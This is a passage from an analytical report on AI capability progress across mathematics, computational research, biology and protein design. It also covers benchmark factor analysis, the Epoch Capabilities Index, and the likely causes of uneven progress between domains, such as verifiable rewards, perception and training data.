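Such lists don't show how often AI succeeds, because companies rarely publish their failures. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. The commenter also cited FrontierMath: Open Problems, a fixed set of 50 problems of which AI had solved three, mostly less interesting ones. At Harvard, thirty mathematicians graded AI solutions to another fixed set, First Proof. They passed solutions to seven of its ten problems, but that total combines the results of four AI systems (Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

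OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was large enough for a better estimate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the other proofs, or their original versions, and had to repair 14.

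Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000, for each full solution.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the longest historical comparison, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most resolved in a single year was four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved perhaps the most famous, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November.

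Ranking the problems matters because AI could inflate a simple count by solving hundreds that few people care about. Something similar seems to have happened in software security, where reports of severe flaws have grown less than reports of all flaws (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). The mathematical results include many prominent problems, though how often papers mention a problem measures interest rather than difficulty.

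Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, make up a minority of AI's results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, they made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had achieved over the previous decade. They made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release.

The burst of solutions does not by itself prove that AI began improving faster in 2026. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a typical famous problem and its log-odds rise by 1.8 a year, as in software, its chance a year later is 6%. The number of solutions would then grow sixfold even though the model improved at a constant rate. Companies also spent more on mathematics, which may have added to the increase. Because each problem can be solved only once, a slowdown in 2027 might mean only that AI had already solved the easier problems on the list.

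Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's work. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he expected some of the ideas to become useful if mathematicians came to understand all 372 papers. That may take people far longer than it took the model to write the papers.

### Computational research

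Reproducing a published study is a convenient test for research agents because the correct result is already known. In CORE-Bench, which Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2024, an agent receives a paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis. The best agent that year, based on GPT-4o, completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor reported a score of 95% for Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, after correcting mistakes in the grading. The same model had scored 42% in the benchmark's original scaffold, so better software around the model accounts for much of the gain.

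In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, writing the code themselves. The best agent earned 21.0% of the available credit on average. On a smaller set of papers, doctoral researchers in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. This gap describes only early 2025, as models have improved a great deal since.

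Results in biology are mixed. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol did very well at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design software. But on BixBench, a test of analysing biological datasets, GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%, barely above GPT-5's 72.8%, according to OpenAI's figures from April 2026. An OpenAI model specialised for the life sciences scored 75.1%. Yet GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-5 on GDPval, a broader test of professional work. Either the models' ability to analyse biological data improved unusually slowly in the seven months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, or the BixBench questions they still get wrong are very hard or faulty.

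### Protein design

Proteins can be designed on a computer, but only laboratory tests can confirm that a design works. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes using general-purpose models to design proteins that bind to chosen target molecules, a task for which biologists normally use specialised models. GPT-6.2 used reasoning and code, and specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

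A success rate of 11% is much more useful here than in freelance work, because a laboratory can test many designs at once and keep the best, while a client who received 20 floor plans would have to check each one. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The true chances probably differ between targets, however. To become a drug, a design that binds must also have the right effect in the body and be safe.

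### What limits laboratory work

AI can propose an experiment in minutes, but someone still has to carry it out. Automated laboratories can do some of this work, though they can be prohibitively expensive. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Scientists' use of Claude reflects these limits. Anthropic's researchers scored research tasks by how well AI could do them in theory, and scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes most physical tasks (*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*).

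Feedback is also slow in biology. A model working on a proof can find a mistake and try again within seconds, but cells take days to grow and an animal study can last months. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) said AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on real experiments.

Checking the results also takes more work. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to test a predicted protein function, scientists have to make the protein and try it in a living system. Even when no experiment is needed, checking uses up some of the time that AI saves. Mihai Codreanu of Google told Hall that, of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

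These delays matter more as AI produces more ideas. Suppose a laboratory can test five ideas a month and its scientists think of six, so the backlog grows by one a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 12, the backlog grows by seven a month, but the laboratory still tests only five. AI can increase the number of discoveries only by helping to choose better ideas or by making the tests faster.

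A survey of 637 American and British scientists suggests that this is already happening in some places. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that AI saved the scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. But about a quarter said their backlog had shrunk. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

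The share of physical work in a field also limits how much AI can speed it up. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only twice as fast. If they take a fifteenth, it can go 15 times as fast. In Anthropic's economic model, research output in statistics and computer science, two fields with little physical work, roughly doubles with AI's current abilities and rises by a factor of up to 15 or 16 if AI takes over every non-physical step. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts.

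### Differences in level and in speed

Some of these kinds of work can be compared by their yearly rise in log-odds, as in other domains. The GPQA figure below is corrected for lucky guesses, and time is measured between model release dates.

| Kind of task | Models compared | Change in score | Rise in log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (GPQA Diamond) | Claude 3 Opus to Grok 4 | 47% to 87% | 1.8 |
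| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 25% to 98% | 4.6 |
| Reproducing papers (CORE-Bench) | GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% to 95% | 2.8 |
| Biological data analysis (BixBench) | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 72.8% to 73.2% | Less than 0.1 |

AI performance on expert questions improved at the same pace as on software. Performance on mathematics has improved faster, and the difference appears to be real. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, software horizons grew elevenfold, equivalent to about 1.9 log-odds a year. Log-odds are imprecise for scores near 100%, but even if Astra's true success rate on FrontierMath were 90%, the rise between the same two models would be 3.0 log-odds a year. The table probably understates the gain in mathematics, because Astra's score is for the hardest tier, whereas Epoch had tested GPT-5 mostly on easier problems.

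Mathematics seems to have improved faster than software only since mid-2025. Between o1 and GPT-5, FrontierMath scores rose from 9% to 25%, or about 1.9 log-odds a year, which was no faster than software. Anyone who measured both rates in 2025 and expected them to stay similar would have badly underestimated progress in mathematics.

The figures for computational research are too uneven to estimate a single rate of progress. The change of scaffold exaggerates the model's progress on CORE-Bench, and the BixBench results cover only seven months.

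AI clearly lags in laboratory work, since it can do few of the physical steps, but nobody can yet say whether it is also improving more slowly there. The protein-design result has no earlier score from a general-purpose model to compare it with, and the survey asked about research as a whole, not about how well AI performs experiments. The pace of discovery also depends on how long experiments take. Even if AI became better at planning them as quickly as it became better at mathematics, a six-month animal study would still take six months.

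## Whether one general ability explains progress in every domain

AI has improved at about the same speed in software, freelance projects, professional documents and expert science questions, with the log-odds of success rising by roughly 2 a year over the periods measured. One possible explanation is that AI models have a single general ability, and that every domain improves as this ability grows. Using factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence, researchers have found a strong common factor in models' benchmark scores. But this factor mainly shows which models are better than others, and it would look the same if some domains were improving much faster than the rest.

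### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, like this invented one:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Model C | 70% | 60% | 75% |

The columns are correlated, which means that a model with a high score in one tends to have a high score in the others. Someone who knew only that C is the strongest model and A the weakest could guess most of the table. Factor analysis finds the single number for each model that best reproduces the correlations between columns, using an equation of this form:

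standardised score = loading × general ability + remainder

To standardise the scores, researchers subtract each benchmark's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading is how strongly a benchmark depends on the general ability. The remainder is whatever the ability doesn't explain, such as a model's particular strength at one test. If the remainders of several coding tests are still correlated, the researchers can add another factor for coding.

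A related method, principal component analysis, summarises all the variation in the table, including variation specific to individual benchmarks, whereas factor analysis counts only the variation that benchmarks share. With either method, researchers must choose how many dimensions to keep. One common test, parallel analysis, keeps a dimension only if it explains more variation than nearly all those found in random tables of the same size.

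### The evidence for one factor

The largest recent analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), uses the public Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. It keeps 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including a version of GDPval, imitate paid or agentic work. The others cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

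The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, or 9.53 out of a total of 12, one unit for each standardised benchmark. Random tables rarely produced a component above 1.79. Chance could easily produce a second component larger than the observed 0.91, so parallel analysis kept only the first. These results come from only the 96 configurations, out of 421, that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

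Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found something very similar in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. One factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. However, they also took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so the two studies are not independent.

In a separate collection of scores from Epoch AI, the rank correlation between two benchmarks is typically 0.79 if they are from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 if they are from different categories. A coding test therefore predicts how models will rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts their ranking on another coding test.

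AI models' scores seem more one-dimensional than people's. The first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human intelligence tests (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). But a sample of AI models usually includes several generations, which makes the correlations between scores stronger.

The factor also describes only the kinds of work in the table. Zhu left out the one benchmark with images, MMMU-Pro, because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to 66 at most. GDPval includes a little media work, but none of Zhu's 12 benchmarks is mainly about design, video or audio. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models picture puzzles from an intelligence test, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' averages on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be as high as 0.7, but the result is a reason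 not to assume the general factor extends to visual work.

### Why a common factor does not imply equal growth

Suppose one new model comes out each year, and each improves on the last by 1 unit of ability in domain A and 3 units in domain B.

| Year | Domain A | Domain B | A, standardised | B, standardised | Months A is behind B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 13 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 8 |
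| 2 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 13 | 19 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 24 |
| 4 | 14 | 22 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 32 |

The two domains have a correlation of exactly 1, so factor analysis finds a single factor that explains all of the variance, even though the separate-rates hypothesis is true by construction here. B improves three times as fast as A, and A falls further behind every year. If each unit were a doubling of the time horizon, the ratio of B's horizon to A's would grow 256-fold in four years.

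This happens because standardising divides each column by its own spread. Scores that rise three times as fast are also three times as spread out, so the division removes the difference in speed. Correlations don't reflect the difference either, because multiplying every score in a column by 3 leaves its correlations unchanged.

Conversely, two domains can improve at the same rate without a common factor. Suppose ability in both domains rises by 1 unit a year, and two companies each release a model every year. One company's models are always 2 units above the trend in A and 2 below it in B, and the other's are the opposite. Over the same five years, the correlation between scores in the two domains is −0.33, although the best score in each rises by 1 unit a year.

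In Krakauer's data, scores grew at different rates on different benchmarks despite one strong factor. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Yet scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 34 points a year on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Part of that difference comes from the percentage scale, because MMLU scores were leveling off near their ceiling. But the 90% figure does not measure whether scores on the two benchmarks were rising at the same speed.

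### Removing the effect of release date

The factor might only reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that models released many years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. If developers improved coding and mathematics every year, scores in the two would be correlated even if the skills had nothing in common.

To test this, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, subtracted that line and repeated the factor analysis on the remainder. A factor would disappear if it were only a shared trend and stay the same size if it were unrelated to time. With three factors extracted, the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

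Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and so reported that the test narrowly failed. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Krakauer made a similar correction to a smaller set of scores, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

A substantial factor therefore remains after the correction. Among models released at about the same time, those better at one kind of task still tend to be better at the others. One likely reason is size, since larger models usually do better on everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor among models on another leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for model size. Developers of frontier models rarely publish their models'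 size, so Zhu could not check this explanation directly.

But the date correction doesn't test the shared-rate hypothesis, because it estimates a separate trend for each benchmark and then discards it. In the example with domains A and B, nothing would be left after the correction. Comparing the discarded trends wouldn't help either, because Zhu had already standardised the scores. Both standardised columns in the example rise by 0.71 a year.

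### Whether several factors predict scores better

Zhu also tested the single factor by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, using either each model's average score or three separate factors. For the four benchmarks of paid or agentic work, the average predicted 77% of the variance and the three factors predicted 81%, so using three factors reduced the squared error by about a sixth.

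The improvement was clear for three of these four benchmarks, and the three factors also did better on seven of the eight others. These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that gave the most accurate predictions. The single factor did better with decision-tree methods, but they were less accurate overall.

The scores contain more than one dimension, although the extra ones are too small for parallel analysis to detect in 96 configurations. After correcting for release date, Zhu extracted three factors that roughly matched agentic work, academic knowledge, and hard reasoning, including physics. The agentic and academic factors were each strongly correlated with the hard-reasoning factor.

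This evidence concerns each model's relative strengths and weaknesses. It shows, for example, that someone choosing an AI model for office work should look at more than its average score. It doesn't show whether AI is improving faster at office work than at physics, because the test would give the same result if every physics score were rescaled to rise twice as fast.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

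The best-known attempt to measure a general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. No single benchmark can cover many years, because it can't distinguish between models that all score near the minimum or maximum. But if enough models have been evaluated on two benchmarks of similar difficulty, their scores show how much harder one is than the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models in this way, using 1,324 scores, or about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

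Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. All three come from the benchmark scores alone, without release dates. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

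WeirdML tests unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Rise in log-odds over those 10 points | 0.8 | 2.1 |

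The formula fits the scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues still consider the single number a simplification, because models can rank differently in different domains.

A single ability is compatible with different speeds of progress because benchmarks differ in slope. Rearranging the formula gives log-odds of α × (C − D), so each extra ECI point raises the log-odds on a benchmark by its slope, α. For the same rise in general capability, log-odds rise more than two and a half times as much on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues interpret a steep slope as a sign that a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. But the slope would also be steep if ability in that domain were growing unusually fast, and overall scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

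The same is true when the index is converted to hours. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. In a domain other than software, the horizon might double only once every 10 points. It could still follow the index perfectly while growing half as fast as the horizon in software.

### Why the domain versions cannot compare speeds

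Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method makes all of them rise at the same overall pace, so their trends don't directly show whether one general ability explains progress in every domain.

To calculate the mathematics version, Epoch AI keeps each mathematics benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then recalculates every model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A result of 160 means the model does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

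The earlier example shows how this removes differences in speed. Domain A rises by 1 unit a year and domain B by 3, so an index that averages them rises by 2. Each index point normally corresponds to half a unit in A and one and a half units in B. The domain versions therefore convert both A's yearly gain of 1 unit and B's gain of 3 units into 2 index points, and their lines on a chart would lie on top of each other.

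The domain versions do show how one model's strengths compare with those of other models. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, which means that its mathematics results are typical of a more capable general model than its software results are. The scores don't mean that AI is better at mathematics than at software, or improving faster at it. Epoch AI says the domain versions can reveal a one-off jump, or a family of models moving from below to above expectations in one field, but not a long-term difference between fields. The cybersecurity version adds 34 benchmarks but uses the same procedure.

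### "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for what its index misses by running a principal component analysis on the scores behind it. The first component explained only about half of the variance, much less than Zhu's 79.4%, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included video, physical reasoning from images and desktop computer use. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from similar models. The size of the general factor therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks as well as on the models.

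A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or running errands for a simulated company, but badly for their general level on video questions, physics puzzles with images and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a test of fixing software and worse on a test of recognising places from photographs, while several Gemini models showed the reverse.

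Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it makes them better at everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but a neglected domain would improve along with the others if there were one underlying ability, and only if a developer worked on it if there were many. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for many abilities, since Anthropic's concentration on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

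That profile, drawn from Claude models of 2024 and 2025, did not last. According to djbinder's survey of open problems, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A component like this one describes the differences among a particular set of models, so it can't be used to predict that mathematics will keep lagging behind agentic work, even at the same company.

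### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew until early 2024 and has since declined. The first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. Because each group covers a short period, the shared upward trend should have little effect on either figure. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies moving from a common approach of building ever-larger models to more specialised designs.

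Seven models are very few for such a comparison, and the rise in average scores from 59% to 80% between the two groups could also explain the result. As models approach a benchmark's maximum score, their scores bunch together, so small chance differences affect the ranking more and correlations fall. For models released after September 2024, the component's share was only 64%, but that figure comes from four models and four benchmarks. Parallel analysis did not confirm a second factor in any group large enough to test.

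Krakauer also reports that once the first component is removed, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is an arithmetic effect, so it is weak evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remaining values must then sum to about zero. If the benchmarks also have similar spreads, this alone makes their average correlation about −0.25, whatever the models' abilities. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, including those between MATH and the science test GPQA Diamond, and between a set of school arithmetic problems and a coding test.

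If the general factor weakened, models of the same age would differ more in what they are good at. The best available score could still rise at the same rate in every domain, as in the example of two companies with opposite strengths, but buyers would have to switch between models more often.

### A model with four abilities

A four-axis model from September 2026 comes closer to measuring speed. It replaces the index's single number with four abilities per AI model. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The analysis also includes groups of people as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Their results make the case against a single number much stronger. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and score near chance on GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite, and a single scale of difficulty can't produce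 both results.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Position of the best AI models in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Around the level of a skilled generalist, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Reaching the level of a skilled generalist |
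| Legacy question answering | Older tests that developers no longer run | Unknown |

The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the calculation far better than a single number did. It also allows each ability to have its own trend. The units on different axes can't be compared directly, but progress on each axis can be roughly compared using the human groups. If recent trends continue, the best AI models will pass a committee of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. On visual puzzles, they start from a similar position relative to people but would only match a single expert by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers in mid-2028. At face value, AI is moving through the human range faster on agentic tasks than on visual puzzles.

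The data are too sparse for these dates to be very reliable. Only 6% of the table's cells contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so many gaps, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes until its builders added two assumptions. They assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last, by more when more time has passed between them. The second assumption builds progress into every axis, so where scores are missing, some of the measured growth may come from the assumption instead of the evidence.

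Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on the agentic axis. In those runs, AI was about to overtake every human group in agentic work. The 95% intervals for most of the crossing dates span several years, and the human scores for agentic tasks come from only a few measurements.

The axes also don't match the domains that matter most for paid work. The agentic capabilities axis covers both software engineering and the Remote Labor Index's design, video and audio projects, so the model can't show whether one is improving faster than the other.

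## Why some kinds of task improve faster

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in software since mid-2025, and Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly than either. A general ability can't explain these differences by itself, but several narrower causes might. These causes lead to different predictions about whether a weak domain will catch up.

| Possible cause of slow progress | Prediction |
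|---|---|
| A program can't check the results | The gap widens until developers have reliable graders |
| Models misread images | The gap lasts until developers train on visual tasks, then closes in jumps |
| Agents lack a tool | The gap can close in a single release |
| Requests leave out information | The domain keeps pace at first, then stalls below 100% |
| Few examples exist to train on | The gap lasts until someone collects or buys the data |
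| Physical results take weeks or months | The gap keeps widening |

### Results that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem and a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. The reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the model to make successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Training a model on its own graded answers takes many attempts. In a small experiment, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a model on about 61,000 of its answers in roughly three hours, using eight graphics processors. Evaluators of freelance projects spend an average of 11 minutes grading each one. At that rate, a person would need more than five years of full-time work to grade the model's answers.

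If easy checking drives progress, progress should have sped up more in checkable domains than elsewhere after developers adopted this method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides evidence on the checkable domains from four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It then tested how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test.

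Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines fit the other three measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. A shorter analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards.

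Alongside reinforcement learning, developers began to let models use much more computing power per answer, and Epoch AI's method can't separate the two effects. Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures mostly reflect programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, which none of its four measures covers. Progress on GDPval, which human experts grade, also sped up after GPT-5, so the acceleration seems to extend at least to office documents.

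The programming test WeirdML is a problem for the simplest version of this explanation, because a computer scores it, yet a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained them for such conditions. If so, models improve faster at a checkable task only when developers train them on something like it. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

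More recent evidence of acceleration also comes from checkable work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex real work.

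METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with AI research. That help could widen the gaps between domains, because an AI agent can change how a coding model is trained and measure the effect by itself, but it needs people to judge whether a design model's pictures have improved.

### Perception

Models still misread images that most people would read correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A model that has misread a picture may reason at length from the wrong facts. If so, reasoning models would have improved visual work less than mathematics.

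The 73% applies to the errors that remain on questions chosen to expose them. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had failed in at least one of four tries. Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

Small error rates like these matter more in long visual projects. If a floor plan required 50 separate readings of a drawing and the model got each one right 97% of the time, it would finish without a mistake only 22% of the time. Halving the error rate would raise that to 47%. A modest improvement in perception could therefore greatly increase the share of design projects a model completes.

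Models do much worse on other tests of vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions on tasks such as counting regions or following a path through an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 answered nine questions correctly (11%) and Claude Fable 5 answered three (4%). Yet Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, so skill at these visual tasks can't explain its lead.

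Perception also improves unevenly from one model to the next. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed a weaker model, Qwen-3.8-Max, at recognising colours. Before Astra was added, eight models had all failed the same 16% of questions in each of three runs, including 62% of the counting questions. Different companies' models also tend to fail in the same way. When five or more models failed a task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Across all the failures in that test, 53% came from perception and 5% from abstract reasoning.

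Perception can still improve quickly. Counting objects and reading text in pictures have definite answers, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites several projects that already use checkable rewards for these tasks. Models have sometimes improved abruptly at narrow visual skills, such as reading sheet music. Judging whether an animation looks professional has no definite answer, so progress there may depend on better graders as well as better perception.

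### Tools

A model can perform below its ability because it lacks a tool, as when Claude Opus 4.1 could not open audio files, or because its scaffold is weak, as with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Fixing such a problem produces a gain only once, so the gain is a poor guide to how fast a domain will improve in the long run.

Tools can also affect the measured growth rate, because a test without tools, like the one by Mertens and colleagues, misses any improvement in how models use them. Performance on computer-use tasks, where agents depend on tools throughout, has improved at roughly the same rate as performance on software tasks.

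### Missing context

An agent may have only the written request, while an employee also knows which spreadsheet is out of date and what the client disliked last time. Naam argues that real work inside OpenAI and Google is far messier than benchmark tasks, and that this helps explain why the models' horizons are so much shorter on that work than on benchmarks.

Missing information limits how high a completion rate can go, because even a highly skilled agent can't supply a fact it can't find. Suppose 30% of jobs leave out something essential and an agent always fails them. If its success rate on the other jobs rises from 20% to 80%, its overall rate rises from 14% to 56%. In log-odds, that is a gain of 2.8 on the other jobs and 2.1 overall. A further rise from 80% to 95% on the other jobs is a gain of 1.6 in log-odds, but only 0.4 overall.

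AI can seem to improve more slowly in domains where agents lack context, even though the models are getting better at the work itself. Employers can supply some of the missing context by giving agents access to old files and messages. Agents also have to recognise when information is missing, and in OSWorld 2.0 they often guessed when they should have asked.

### Scarce training data

Code and mathematics are plentiful on the public internet, while the working files of architects and sound engineers are mostly private. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) provides some evidence that this availability affects how easily models improve at a task. Models improved substantially at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer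 in the text that models first learn from, and gains on these tasks came mainly from training on them directly.

Difficulty might explain the difference, since the hardest tasks gained little or nothing from training on other subjects. All of these tasks have checkable answers, so verifiability can't explain it.

A shortage of data is easier to fix than most of the other causes. Developers can buy professionals' past work, as the Remote Labor Index did, or turn customers' workflows into training tasks, as OpenAI is doing with Ironclad. The right data can help quickly, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon's fine-tuning experiment showed for literary prose. Data on rare or confidential work will be harder to obtain.

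### Slow physical feedback

Reinforcement learning is much less practical when each result takes weeks. A laboratory that tested five ideas a month would need about a thousand years to produce as many results as Yin and colleagues used in three hours. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only where scientists understand the system well enough to simulate it. Some desk work has the same problem. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success takes a long time to confirm.

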